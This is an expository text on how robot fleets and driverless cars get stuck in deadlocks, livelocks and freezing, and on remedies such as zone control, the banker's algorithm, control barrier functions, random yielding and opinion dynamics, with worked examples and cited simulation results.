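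A simpler alternative is to have all the robots finish each step before any starts the next, but *Should I Replan?* (2026) notes that this prolongs the whole operation. Dunkel (2024) proves in *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* that enforcing only the order makes the waits written into a plan generally redundant, and shows that removing them can speed up real robots.

The order rule still causes unnecessary waiting. If T were absent, S could drive through Y and Z while R stood in X, but the rule would make S wait outside. *Bidirectional Temporal Plan Graph* (2024) contrasts two such cases. Letting the punctual robot go first would leave two robots facing each other in one case, but would safely save time in the other. The method allows either order when both are safe. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) and *Receding Horizon Re-ordering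 of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* (2023) re-order delayed vehicles while they drive and guarantee that they won't collide or deadlock.

Replacing the whole plan can bring deadlocks back. Suppose vehicle R has to pass crossing P and then Q, while vehicle S has to pass Q and then P. If R must wait for S at P, and S must wait for R at Q, neither can move, although both crossings are empty. No single workable plan contains both rules, but a fleet can end up with an inconsistent order when vehicles deviate from their plan and new instructions arrive. Lin and colleagues ran three planners, including PIBT and LaCAM, on eight simulated floors and made vehicles keep strictly to the planned order. Of 126 runs, 80 ended in deadlock.

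### Zone control and the banker's algorithm

Automated guided vehicles (AGVs) carry goods along set routes in factories and warehouses. According to *Applications of polling systems* (2014), most AGV systems prevent collisions with zone control, in which a controller divides the floor into zones and admits only one vehicle to each at a time. Deadlock can still occur, as it did in X, Y and Z, even though each never held more than one robot. *Hybrid quantum-classical computation for automatic guided vehicles scheduling* (2023), which models an operating factory with one vehicle per zone, warns that resolving deadlocks in limited space is hard even with few vehicles.

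The controller therefore has to refuse some requests for empty zones. A classic way to decide which to refuse is the banker's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra devised for allocating a computer's resources. Suppose a bank has promised loans to several customers and paid out part of each. Customers may repay nothing until they have received the full amount. The bank makes another payment only if it could still complete all the loans in some order, using each customer's repayment to fund the next. In traffic control, the zones correspond to the bank's money, and the zones on a vehicle's route correspond to its promised loan.

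At second 3 of the example, R holds X and still needs Y, T holds Z and still needs X, and S requests Y. If the controller granted the request, no zone would be free and every vehicle would still need one more, so none could finish. The controller therefore denies it. R can then take Y and leave, after which T can take X and leave, leaving the ring free for S.

The algorithm can also block harmless moves, because it treats every zone a vehicle acquires as held until the vehicle finishes its route. Suppose a one-way ring has four zones, with one vehicle going from zone 1 to zone 3 and another from zone 3 to zone 1. Each needs the zone the other holds, so the algorithm classifies the state as unsafe, but both can drive round at the same time because each frees its zone by leaving it. Müller adds that the algorithm requires a fixed number of participants and each one's maximum demand in advance.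 He concludes that it cannot be used directly for robots that acquire and release floor space as they move.

Lin and colleagues use a check that takes this movement into account. Their floor consists of one-way segments between crossings, and each segment has room for at least two vehicles in single file. The check is meant to prevent a ring of full segments in which the front vehicle in each segment needs to enter the next. Eight vehicles can form such a ring around a block of four segments with two places each, even if the rest of the floor is empty. Unlike ordinary congestion, the ring does not clear when demand falls, but only if a vehicle changes its route. When a vehicle requests entry to a segment, the check works as follows.

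1. If the segment is full, the answer is no. If it would still have a free place afterwards, the answer is yes.
2. If the vehicle would take the last place, the program looks up where the front vehicle in that segment is going next. If that next segment is also full, it looks up where the front vehicle there is going, and so on.
3. If this chain reaches an exit, a segment with room or the segment that the vehicle is leaving, the answer is yes. If the chain leads back to the segment that the vehicle wants to enter, the answer is no.

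When seven vehicles are circling the block, the check stops an eighth from turning in and taking the last free place. A vehicle already on the block may move into that place because it frees the one it leaves, so the vehicles can keep circling. The check relies on each segment having at least two places. In general, deciding whether a state is safe is NP-hard.

In OpenRing, the planner proposes routes and an order of passage, but the order expires after a set time, so an inconsistent order cannot block vehicles forever. None of the 126 OpenRing runs deadlocked. In 12 paired runs with unexpected stops and late position reports, OpenRing also delivered more vehicles than rolling-horizon replanning. All the runs were simulations, some with a detailed physical model of a commercial vehicle.

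The guarantee limits traffic. To avoid getting stuck in a crossing, each vehicle must be guaranteed a place beyond it before entering. A segment with *B* places can have at most *B* vehicles in it or on their way into it. If each takes *T* seconds to drive through, the segment carries at most *B*/*T* vehicles per second. With two places and a drive of ten seconds, the limit is 12 vehicles a minute.

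### Vehicles that share out the zones themselves

If a central controller fails, the whole fleet is left without control. *Distributed Collision-free Protocol for AGVs in Industrial Environments* (Marino, Fagiolini and Pallottino, 2011) describes an alternative. Each vehicle keeps a virtual sign-board with its priority, position, route and waiting time, which other vehicles within radio range can read. When several vehicles request the same zone, the one with the highest priority gets it. The others wait and, after a set time, look for another route.

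Doors and one-lane corridors have stricter rules. A vehicle must claim the whole stretch before entering and then has top priority until it leaves, so two vehicles cannot meet in the middle. The vehicle that has waited longest outside goes next, which prevents starvation there.

In one simulation, four vehicles approached a crossing from four sides, and each needed to go straight across. The two with the lowest priorities planned routes around the crossing, and one of the remaining two waited for the other. Without the new routes, all four would have blocked one another.

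A vehicle also checks for a local deadlock by looking for a free zone next to its own. If a neighbouring zone contains a vehicle that has not yet reached its destination, the search continues from that zone, as far as radio range allows. If the searching vehicle finds a free zone, the vehicles in between can move up one after another to make room. The livelock check looks for a path the vehicle could follow for the next few steps, and it rules out a livelock only for those steps.

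Marino and colleagues acknowledge that vehicles with such limited information cannot identify a deadlock across the whole site. A vehicle that finds only occupied zones within range cannot tell a long queue from a closed ring. Marino and colleagues also limit the fleet to one vehicle fewer than the number of zones in the smallest room, in case every vehicle has its destination there. If that room has eight zones, the limit is seven vehicles, even in a very large factory.

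### Queues at busy destinations

Late robots are a particular problem at pickup points, where the next robot may arrive before the last has left. One older way to prevent jams is to let only one robot at a time accept a job at each pickup point. On a site with few pickup points, this leaves much of the fleet without work. Yamauchi and colleagues instead let several robots accept jobs there and wait their turn at standby places, the safe waiting squares described earlier. In their simulations of maze-like sites, this method outperformed the older rule.

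The number of standby places depends on how many loops the map has. On a ring of eight squares with a pickup point on a short branch, one robot can wait anywhere on the ring except at the junction, since others can still reach the pickup point the other way round. Once it has stopped, the ring becomes an open line. Every remaining square is either a dead end or part of some other square's only connection, so a second robot has no standby place. In general, each waiting robot uses up at least one independent loop, so a site with three such loops can have at most three robots on standby at once, not counting those in their own parking spaces.

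### Why adding robots can reduce throughput

If *n* robots each take *T* steps on average to complete a task, the fleet completes *n*/*T* tasks per step. Adding robots increases this rate as long as *T* grows by a smaller percentage than *n*. In a nearly empty building *T* hardly changes, but in a crowded one each new robot increases *T* by making others wait or take detours.

In the earlier table of Eder and colleagues' results for the planner PLATM, throughput is highest with 400 robots. Dividing the number of robots by the tasks completed per step gives a time per task of about 80 steps with 100 robots, 120 with 400 and 380 with 800. The time per task rose by only half as the fleet quadrupled from 100 to 400 robots, then tripled as the fleet doubled to 800.

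In a warehouse with narrow aisles, throughput can start falling with far fewer vehicles. Müller simulated a site with three to nine AGVs and storage aisles 15, 30 or 45 metres long, and compared three ways of handling deadlocks. *Prevention* rules out deadlocks through fixed restrictions, such as one-way routes. *Avoidance* allows two-way traffic but controls entry to each aisle, much like a traffic light. *Detection and recovery* lets deadlocks happen and then reroutes one of the vehicles.

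In one of the layouts, throughput under prevention fell sharply with more than about five to seven vehicles, because each transport involved more waiting. Avoidance worked better with larger fleets and longer aisles. Detection and recovery often had shorter waiting times with few vehicles, but it resolved hundreds of deadlocks in eight simulated hours, with an average detour of about 20 metres per deadlock.

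In a second series, vehicles also broke down. When each was available 99% of the time and repairs took five minutes on average, avoidance achieved up to 120 transports an hour with seven vehicles, a figure prevention did not reach even with ten. An operator in this position would gain more from switching from prevention to avoidance than from buying three more vehicles.

### Robots that learn to handle deadlocks

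Müller also tested whether robots could learn to deal with deadlocks through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The robots moved on grids representing three warehouse layouts and a production hall. They pooled their experience to learn one shared policy, but each then chose its own moves based on its position, its goal and what it could sense nearby. They received rewards for reaching their goals and for all being at their goals at the same time.

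Müller compared two learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, with two planners, conflict-based search and MA-A*. In MA-A*, each robot searches for its own route and adjusts it on the way. The table shows how often each method got four robots to their goals from random starting positions.

| Layout | MA-A* | Conflict-based search | PPO (learned) | IMPALA (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with straight aisles | 100% | 83% | 96% | 90% |
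| The same with dead ends | 23% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Warehouse with fishbone aisles | 44% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Production hall | 34% | 77% | 97% | 93% |

Learning made the biggest difference where there were dead ends. In the warehouse with straight aisles, MA-A* solved every case without any training. When conflict-based search succeeded, it found shorter solutions than PPO. With dead ends, its median solution took 28 steps and PPO's took 38, although that comparison is skewed because conflict-based search solved only a third of the cases.

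The success rates probably understate what the planners can do. Conflict-based search always finds a solution if it has enough time, so its failures reflect the one-minute limit, and a faster program might solve many more cases. The learned policies had already trained on the layouts. The comparison also leaves out zone control and PIBT, which warehouses would be more likely to use, so it does not show whether learning beats them.

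Müller trained the policies with four robots, and they became less reliable with larger fleets. In the warehouse with straight aisles, PPO did well with up to eight robots and failed completely with more than seventeen, while conflict-based search failed completely with more than thirteen. A single controller that learned to choose all the robots' moves together worked in the smallest test scenarios, but it failed to learn a useful policy in the warehouses, where four robots had 625 possible joint moves at every step.

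Policies also transferred poorly to other buildings. A PPO policy trained only in the production hall averaged 34% success across all four layouts. Adding the fishbone warehouse to the training raised this to 58% with the same amount of practice, so training in a second layout helped more than further practice in the first. However, Müller trained each policy only once, and another run might give different figures.

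The least encouraging results came from a more realistic simulation of a factory with single-lane, two-way tracks. Vehicles gained a point for each finished product they delivered, lost a point for a collision, and lost 0.01 points per second for each of two workstations that stood idle. Many of the learned policies kept the vehicles still, which lost 0.01 × 2 × 1,000 = 20 points over 1,000 seconds but was safer than risking collisions. The best settings in the final search lost an average of 16.9 points, only slightly better than not moving.

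### Evidence from working warehouses

The figures for congestion and deadlock here come from simulations, which show how robots can block one another but not how often this happens in a working warehouse. Müller notes a lack of comprehensive studies of learning methods in real warehouses and factories. He also reports that industry still relies mainly on preventing deadlocks with exclusive zones and cautious routes, although this gave poor throughput in his simulations. Prevention may still be reasonable at sites that run well below capacity, where some extra waiting does little harm.

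Operators can also leave out deadlock handling and have maintenance staff restart stuck vehicles. Computer scientists call this the ostrich algorithm. It makes sense if deadlocks are rare and cheap to clear, which an operator would have to check in its own vehicle logs and repair records.

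## Robots that avoid each other locally and get stuck face to face

Two cleaning robots from different suppliers can meet in an office corridor where no fleet planner controls both. Each then relies on local avoidance, choosing its next movement many times a second from what it senses nearby. Good local avoidance methods can guarantee that the robots won't collide, but not that they will get past each other. When the robots meet head-on, the calculation that prevents a collision can make both stop permanently.

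### Velocity obstacles and shared responsibility

Suppose robot R is driving east and robot S is driving west towards it. R's *velocity obstacle* is the set of velocities that would make it hit S if S kept its current speed and direction. R stays safe for the moment by choosing a velocity outside this set.

This works less well when S uses the same method. Each robot swerves far enough to prevent the collision by itself. R then treats S's new course as fixed, so driving straight ahead looks safe again and R straightens out. S does the same, which puts them back on a collision course. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, note that plain velocity obstacles are prone to such oscillations. A later version, *reciprocal* velocity obstacles, avoids the oscillations by dividing the correction between the two robots.

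*Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA) extends this to any number of robots. For each neighbour, a robot finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set look-ahead time, and it makes half of that change itself. If every possible velocity is plotted as a point, this rules out the points on one side of a straight line and leaves a half-plane of permitted velocities. With several neighbours, the robot picks the velocity that lies in all the half-planes and is closest to the one it would choose on an empty floor. Finding this velocity is a linear program, which computers solve very quickly.

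In a corridor too narrow for passing, R and S can only change speed. If *d* is the distance between their centres, *D* the smallest safe distance and *τ* the look-ahead time, together they may close the gap by at most *d* − *D* in time *τ*, so each may drive at up to (*d* − *D*)/(2*τ*). If *D* is 1 metre, *τ* is 2 seconds and the robots normally drive at 1 metre per second, each must slow to 0.75 metres per second when they are 4 metres apart. At 2 metres apart, the limit is 0.25 metres per second. At 1 metre, neither may move forward.

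When two robots meet on an open floor, the smallest correction that avoids a collision is often a slight turn, and they pass. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for doorways, hallways and crossings. It describes ORCA-type methods as effective for pairs of robots but prone to stalling in symmetrical situations, such as a head-on meeting in a hallway, unless another rule determines which robot gives way.

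### Control barrier functions and the head-on case

A control barrier function measures how much safety the robots have in reserve. For R and S it can be *h* = *d*² − *D*², which is positive when they are more than *D* apart and zero when they are exactly *D* apart. The controller enforces the condition

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant. The reserve may shrink, but only ever more slowly as it runs out, so it never becomes negative.

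Each robot also has a desired velocity *û*, which points straight at its goal regardless of other robots. The controller picks the velocity *u* that minimises |*u* − *û*|² subject to the safety condition, which is the smallest change to the desired velocity that still satisfies the condition.

Now put R and S on a straight line, each with its goal somewhere beyond the other. Because *h* = *d*² − *D*², its rate of change is 2*d* times the rate of change of *d*. The safety condition then lets the distance shrink at no more than *γ*(*d*² − *D*²)/2*d*. Each robot gets half of this, so its top speed towards the other is

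*γ*(*d*² − *D*²)/4*d*.

The table shows the result for *D* = 1 metre, *γ* = 2 per second and a desired speed of 1 metre per second.

| Distance between R and S | Permitted speed of each | Actual speed of each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.42 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

At *d* = *D*, R may stand still, reverse or move sideways. Standing still differs from its desired velocity by 1 metre per second, so the squared difference is 1. Reversing at 0.5 metres per second would make it 1.5² = 2.25, and moving sideways at that speed would make it 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Stopping is therefore the smallest safe correction for R, and the same holds for S. (Strictly, *d* approaches *D* without quite reaching it.) Each robot now waits for the other to clear its path, so the wait-for graph has a loop. They would stop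 even in an empty hall, because moving sideways only increases the squared difference.

Grover and colleagues prove that the robots get stuck even if they are tuned differently. If R approaches its goal more aggressively than S, it has to start braking earlier, but both still stop at distance *D*. They compare the deadlock to a balance of forces, in which each robot's goal pulls it forward exactly as hard as the other robot pushes it back.

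A deadlock between two robots is fragile because both robots and both goals must lie exactly on one line. When Grover and colleagues tested small wheeled Khepera robots, sensor noise made this alignment hard to achieve, so they had to start the two robots in a simulated deadlock. Three robots did get stuck on real hardware when they started at the corners of a triangle, each with its goal on the opposite side. They stopped in the middle until somebody intervened. A robot that drifts past one neighbour in this arrangement probably soon comes up against the other. The number of ways to get stuck also grows quickly with the number of robots. Grover and colleagues counted the possible patterns of which robots stand exactly *D* from which others, and found one for two robots, four for three and 18 for four.

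### Stepping aside to the same side

R and S can also block each other without stopping. Suppose the corridor has room for two lanes and both robots are in the north lane. Each robot changes lanes if another robot is in its way and the other lane is empty. Both move to the south lane at the same moment and meet there face to face. The north lane is now empty, so they both move back, as people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor. This is a livelock, and it can go on forever if the robots have identical rules and reaction times.

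A safety guarantee doesn't prevent this oscillation, because the robots never come too close to each other. A detector that checks only for stationary robots will miss it. Grover and colleagues saw no oscillation in their simulations with control barrier functions, so they analysed only deadlock.

The dance and the head-on deadlock have the same cause. Two robots with the same software, like two cars with the same driving system, make the same choice in the same situation, so something has to make one of them act differently.

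### Random moves and keep-right rules

The simplest remedy is to have the robots choose at random. Suppose that in each round, R and S each toss a coin to decide whether to change lanes or stay. They get past each other when exactly one changes lanes, which happens half the time. The chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is 1/32, or about 3%. It keeps shrinking, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees success.

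Random moves work less well in larger groups. If *N* robots stand around a doorway and each moves forward with probability ½, the chance that exactly one moves is *N*/2ᴺ. That is 50% for two robots, 38% for three and 1% for ten. A lower probability of moving would help a large group, but to choose it, each robot would need to know roughly how many others were waiting.

For robots stopped at distance *D*, a small random push in the right direction is enough to start them moving again. Grover and colleagues object that the same controller then takes over again and may cause another deadlock. The push can also bring the robots closer than the safe distance. They instead have the two robots circle each other at exactly *D* until they have swapped places, after which both can drive straight to their goals. They prove that two robots then won't fall back into deadlock. They also tested the method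 on real robots, including a version in which three robots rotate as a triangle. Halfway through the manoeuvre the two robots are side by side, so a corridor must be at least as wide as *D* plus the width of one robot.

A keep-right rule requires no manoeuvre. R's right is the south side of the corridor and S's right is the north side, so they move apart. *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) compares this rule with ordinary shortest-path planning for two robots in a hallway. The shortest paths overlapped along most of their length, and one robot had to wait until the other had finished. With the keep-right rule, neither had to wait.

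This guarantee holds only if every robot follows the same rule and there is room for two to pass, so keeping right doesn't help at a door one robot wide. It also doesn't help where paths cross. A related rule for crossings is to give way to any robot coming from the right. This works for two or three robots arriving from different sides, because at least one of them has nobody on its right. With four, each has another on its right, so they all wait. The 2026 planner instead lets one robot into the crossing at a time, and it got groups of two and three robots through this way. Chandra and colleagues add that rules based on left and right can be unfair and can force a fast robot to brake suddenly for a slow one.

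### Priorities and speed differences

Robots can also have unequal priority. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, propose a central controller for robots whose corridors cross at a shared conflict zone. The controller balances each robot's desired acceleration against a table of preferences about who yields to whom. For two robots with accelerations *a*₁ and *a*₂, the asymmetric part of the cost is

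−*b*(*q*₁₂ − *q*₂₁)(*a*₁ − *a*₂),

where *b* is the strongest possible braking and *q*₁₂ and *q*₂₁ are the two preferences. If *q*₁₂ is larger, the cost falls when robot 1 accelerates more than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to go first.

Rostomyan and colleagues prove that the robots cannot all stay stopped before the crossing if one of them has preference over every other and every robot's desired acceleration is positive when it is standing still. The proof covers only situations in which no robot has yet cleared the conflict zone, so once the first has gone, the guarantee applies to the rest only if one of them has preference over all the others. This is always the case when the robots are ranked from first to last, but not when preferences are circular, with robot 1 ahead of 2, 2 ahead of 3 and 3 ahead of 1.

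In simulation, two robots started from rest 30 metres from the centre of the crossing, with a target speed of 3 metres per second. The preferred robot went first, and swapping the preferences reversed the order. But when the preferred robot failed and braked to a stop 10 metres short of the centre, the other went ahead. If the preferred robot fails inside the conflict zone, the other stops at the edge, safe but stuck. Permanent priorities can also keep a low-ranked robot waiting indefinitely at a busy crossing. PIBT prevents this in a warehouse by raising robots' priorities over time.

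A small difference in speed can settle the order without a ranking, provided that it begins early enough. Chen and Chandra (2025), in *LIVEPOINT*, consider two robots of length *l*, both at distance *d* from the point where their paths meet. The first has to travel *d* + *l* to get completely clear before the second has travelled *d*. If they start at almost the same speed, the first must therefore be faster by a factor of about

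1 + *l*/*d*.

The LIVEPOINT controller looks at the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. An angle near zero means that they are heading for the same place at the same time. When the angle drops below 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), the controller changes a robot's speed but not its path. When the robots are ten robot lengths away, a 10% difference in speed is enough for one to go first. At one length away, the first has to be twice as fast.

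This method also becomes harder to use with more robots. Chen and Chandra require a factor of at least two between every pair, so each robot in a group may drive at no more than half the speed of the next faster one. If the fastest of five robots drives at 1 metre per second, the slowest can drive at no more than about 6 centimetres per second. Exact ties are another problem, because their proof that there is a single best correction assumes that no two speeds are equal. *LiveNet* (2024) describes a related method that calculates when each robot will reach the possible collision point and keeps the earlier one ahead, so it also needs the arrival times to differ.

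A group that is already stuck can switch to joint planning. Chandra and colleagues describe a hybrid called ORCA-MAPF, in which robots use ORCA until their average speed falls below a threshold. Nearby robots then share their positions, divide the area into a grid and each solve the same path-finding problem. Because they start from the same information and use the same procedure, they arrive at the same plan without a central controller. According to the survey, this raised the success rate from 15% to 99% in some tests. The robots do need to communicate and run compatible software, so two suppliers would have to arrange this in advance.

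### Doorway and crossing experiments

Chen and Chandra tested LIVEPOINT with two simulated four-rotor drones in a doorway and at a crossing. The doorway was 0.3 metres wide and each drone was 0.2 metres wide, so only one could pass at a time. Both drones started at the same distance from the bottleneck and had 16 seconds to reach their goals. Chen and Chandra compared LIVEPOINT with methods including MPC-CBF, which combines control barrier functions with planning a short way ahead, and MPNet, which plans paths with a neural network. They ran each method 50 times in each setting.

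| Method | Doorway | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA, adapted | 50 collisions | 50 collisions |
| MPC-CBF | 50 collisions | 50 deadlocks |
| MPNet | 50 collisions | 50 collisions |
| LIVEPOINT without speed changes | 50 collisions | 50 collisions |
| LIVEPOINT | 50 successes | 50 successes |

The row without speed changes is the most informative because that version differs from full LIVEPOINT only in lacking the rule that breaks the tie. MPC-CBF's deadlocks at the crossing are consistent with the head-on derivation. Chen and Chandra attribute them to safety constraints with fixed settings, which give the robots no way to resolve a perfectly symmetrical approach.

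The ORCA collisions are harder to interpret. ORCA's safety guarantee holds only for robots that can change velocity instantly, which a quadrotor cannot do. Chen and Chandra also built ORCA's avoidance rule into their own controller instead of running the standard method. The collisions are therefore weak evidence of how ordinary ORCA performs in doorways, where the more common complaint is that robots stall.

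Each method had the same outcome in all 50 runs of a given setting. The runs were probably close copies of one another, so a 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it would be from 50 different doorways. The experiments also involved only two robots, and LIVEPOINT updated them in turn, always starting with the same one. That fixed order is a small asymmetry that two independent robots would not have.

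Giving way delayed the second drone by a few seconds. In the doorway, the first drone arrived after 9.1 seconds and the second after 11.7. At the crossing, the times were 6.6 and 9.8 seconds. The second drone went through the doorway at less than a third of the first one's speed. Chandra and colleagues recommend measuring delay against the time each robot would take alone, but Chen and Chandra don't give those times, so the differences between the drones' arrival times are only a rough guide to the delay.

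Corridors raise the same problem for larger groups. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) treats the passage as a game in which several robots must choose compatible strategies without central control or explicit communication. Each robot has a numerical "opinion" about its available strategies. This opinion changes over time and determines which strategy the robot adopts. The aim is for the robots to settle on compatible strategies before they block the corridor.

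### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd can get stuck because of what its planner predicts. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*, in which the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once the robot's surroundings are complex enough, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out that a workable path typically exists.

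Suppose a robot needs a gap of 1.2 metres and three people are walking towards it side by side, with gaps of 0.9 metres between them. If the planner predicts that each person will keep walking straight ahead, it finds no route between them and the robot stops. But two neighbouring people could make the gap wide enough by each moving 15 centimetres aside.

One explanation for freezing is uncertainty. Cautious predictions give each person a wide range of possible positions, and with several people these ranges can cover the whole floor. Trautman and Krause argue that neither the prediction of individual people nor its uncertainty contributes much to freezing, so more accurate predictions wouldn't solve the problem. The example supports them, because even a planner that knew exactly where each person would walk if the robot weren't there would find only 0.9 metres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and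 Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) accepts that uncertainty contributes, but also concludes that a robot needs a model of how it and the people around it jointly avoid each other.

A robot can also avoid places where it is likely to freeze. The method in *Frozone* (2020) identifies pedestrians who might trap the robot, works out the zone where this could happen and steers the robot around it. According to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely above a certain crowd density unless people cooperate.

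A robot frozen in a crowd is usually closer to starvation than deadlock, because the people around it keep walking instead of waiting for it to move. But if two robots with the same kind of planner meet at a doorway, each may wait for the other to clear the way, and neither will move.

R and S can also get stuck if each one's planner assumes the other will move aside. Both then keep going until their collision avoidance stops them at distance *D*. ORCA avoids this by assigning each robot half of the correction, but a pedestrian or a robot with different software may not make its half.

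A planner can correct its predictions of other robots' actions as they move. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (Jankovic and Santillo, 2020) compared several control-barrier methods in randomised simulations. Robots that calculated only their own actions made less progress towards their destinations than robots that also took the others' actions into account. In one method, each robot estimated what all the others would do and corrected its estimate when they behaved differently. This method performed as well as a central controller, although the robots did not communicate.

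## Who goes first when every car runs the same driving software

Robots with identical controllers can stop face to face because each makes the same choice. Driverless cars can do the same, since cars in one fleet usually run the same driving system. Chance, small differences between the cars, or a traffic rule can settle who goes first, but none of these breaks every tie. Researchers have found many situations in simulation where copies of one driving system block each other.

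### The yielding game

Cars A and B are back at opposite ends of the one-lane street, and neither has entered it. At each short time step, each car chooses to go or wait without knowing the other's choice.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | both enter and have to brake | A drives through, then B |
| **A waits** | B drives through, then A | nobody moves |

*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of choices in which no vehicle can do better by changing only its own choice. If neither car chooses at random, this game has two equilibria, one in which only A goes and one in which only B goes. Both cars waiting is not an equilibrium, because either car would do better by going while the other waits.

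Neither car has this information, however, and a wrong guess can be much worse than waiting a step. Suppose A treats both cars starting at once as being as bad as 1,000 steps of waiting. A should then go only if it estimates less than about a one in a thousand chance that B will also go. Otherwise it waits, and B waits too because it makes the same calculation.

### Why the same program makes the same choice

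A deterministic driving system always makes the same decision when it has the same inputs, which here include everything the car has sensed and done so far. Suppose cars A and B run the same system and are waiting at opposite ends of a street. Each sees an empty lane with another car waiting at the far end, so their inputs are the same and they both go or both wait. Their situations are still identical afterwards, so they make the same decision again.

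Storing the earlier steps doesn't help, because both cars store the same record. A timer doesn't help either, because if each car waits three seconds before going, they start together.

Qi, Sun and colleagues generalize this argument in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) to two agents whose situation stays the same when they swap places. In their example, two robots stand together between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. If both robots follow the same deterministic rules, they choose the same bay.

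Designers often avoid the problem by assigning roles in advance, such as leader and follower. Qi and colleagues object that this fails when an agent meets a copy of itself, since both may claim priority. A more promising rule is to do the opposite of the other car, which works against any car whose choice is already fixed. When two copies meet, the rule allows either car to go first but doesn't determine which, because each car's choice depends on the other's.

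The argument applies only when the scene looks the same to both cars. At an ordinary crossing, A may have B on its right while B has A on its left, so the same program can give them different instructions. Even on the narrow street, two real cars never receive exactly the same sensor data, but a small difference helps only if the software responds to it. If the rule is to wait until the other car has clearly given way, both cars will keep waiting even if B stopped ten centimetres further back.

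### Going at random

Suppose each car goes with probability *p* at each step, independently of the other. The cars need separate random numbers, because two copies of a random-number generator produce the same sequence if they start from the same value. Both cars wait with probability (1 − *p*)², exactly one goes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and both go with probability *p*².

The chance that at least one car moves in a given step is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)² = *p*(2 − *p*). The average number of steps until the first movement, counting the step in which it happens, is one divided by this chance:

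1/(*p*(2 − *p*)).

The share of first movements that are double starts is the chance of both going divided by the chance of any movement:

*p*²/(*p*(2 − *p*)) = *p*/(2 − *p*).

In this model, two waiting cars each start with probability *p* at every step, independently of each other. With *p* = 0.1, the first movement comes after an average of 1/0.19, or about 5.3 steps, and both cars start together in 0.1/1.9, or about 5%, of cases. With *p* = 0.5, the average wait falls to 1/0.75, or about 1.3 steps, but both cars start together in a third of cases. The average wait times the risk of starting together is 1/(2 − *p*)², which is close to ¼ when *p* is small, so halving the risk roughly doubles the wait.

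The best value of *p* depends on how much time a double start wastes. A step must be long enough for one car to notice that the other has started, so half a second is a reasonable figure. If both cars brake immediately and try again, a double start might cost 8 extra steps, or four seconds. If they have to reverse out of the street, it might cost 80 steps, or 40 seconds. On average, there are *p*/(2(1 − *p*)) double starts before one car finally starts alone. If each costs *c* extra steps, the average time until a car starts alone is

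(1 + *cp*²)/(2*p*(1 − *p*)).

| *p* | Steps to first movement | Double starts | Steps until one car starts alone, *c* = 8 | Steps until one car starts alone, *c* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 0.5% | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 5% | 6 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 14% | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 33% | 6 | 42 |

When a double start wastes 8 steps, *p* = 0.25 is best, and cars with *p* = 0.1 take as long as cars with *p* = 0.5. When it wastes 80 steps, *p* = 0.1 is best. These figures include only lost time, so *p* should be lower still if a double start could also cause a crash.

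More cars increase the risk of a simultaneous start. If four cars are waiting for the same conflict zone and each goes with probability 0.1 at each step, the first movement comes after only 2.9 steps on average, but in 15% of cases two or more cars start together.

### Making a small difference larger

Qi and colleagues have the two agents react to each other before they commit. As in the corridor method described earlier, each agent has a numerical "opinion", and here its sign determines the choice. In the charging-bay example it selects a bay, and on the narrow street a positive opinion could mean going and a negative one waiting. With *z*₁ for A's opinion and *z*₂ for B's, A's opinion changes according to

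d*z*₁/d*t* = −3*z*₁ + 3 tanh(3(*z*₁ − *z*₂)).

B uses the same equation with *z*₁ and *z*₂ swapped. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate of change of the difference *D* = *z*₁ − *z*₂:

d*D*/d*t* = −3*D* + 6 tanh(3*D*).

For small *D*, tanh(3*D*) is about 3*D*, so the right-hand side is about 15*D*. The difference therefore grows exponentially, by a factor of 100 in about 0.3 seconds if *t* is in seconds. The opinions settle near 1 and −1, and the cars make opposite choices. If B has already committed and no longer reacts, A takes the other role.

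If *D* is exactly zero, it stays zero and the tie remains, so the method relies on some initial difference, which real sensors and motors will almost always supply. Each car also needs the other's opinion, which it can receive in a message or estimate from the other's movement. Lin and Tian mention creeping forward and hesitating as signals that drivers already use at junctions without traffic lights. Two cars running the same software can creep forward together too, so the signal is useful only if the software makes the car that is slightly behind give way.

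### Arrival order and the car on the right

Traffic rules settle most ties using differences that both cars can see. At an all-way stop, common in North America, every road into the crossing has a stop sign. The usual rule is that the first car to stop goes first. If two stop at the same time, the one on the left gives way to the one on the right.

Arrival order also prevents starvation. A car at the stop line waits for at most one car on each of the other three roads, because cars that arrive later go after it. But it isn't always the fastest order. In *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks*, Varma, Quan and colleagues (2026) simulated connected cars that tell each other their intentions and then commit to going or yielding. Whenever the cars' paths actually conflicted, the last car got through sooner than under a strict first-come,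 first-served rule.

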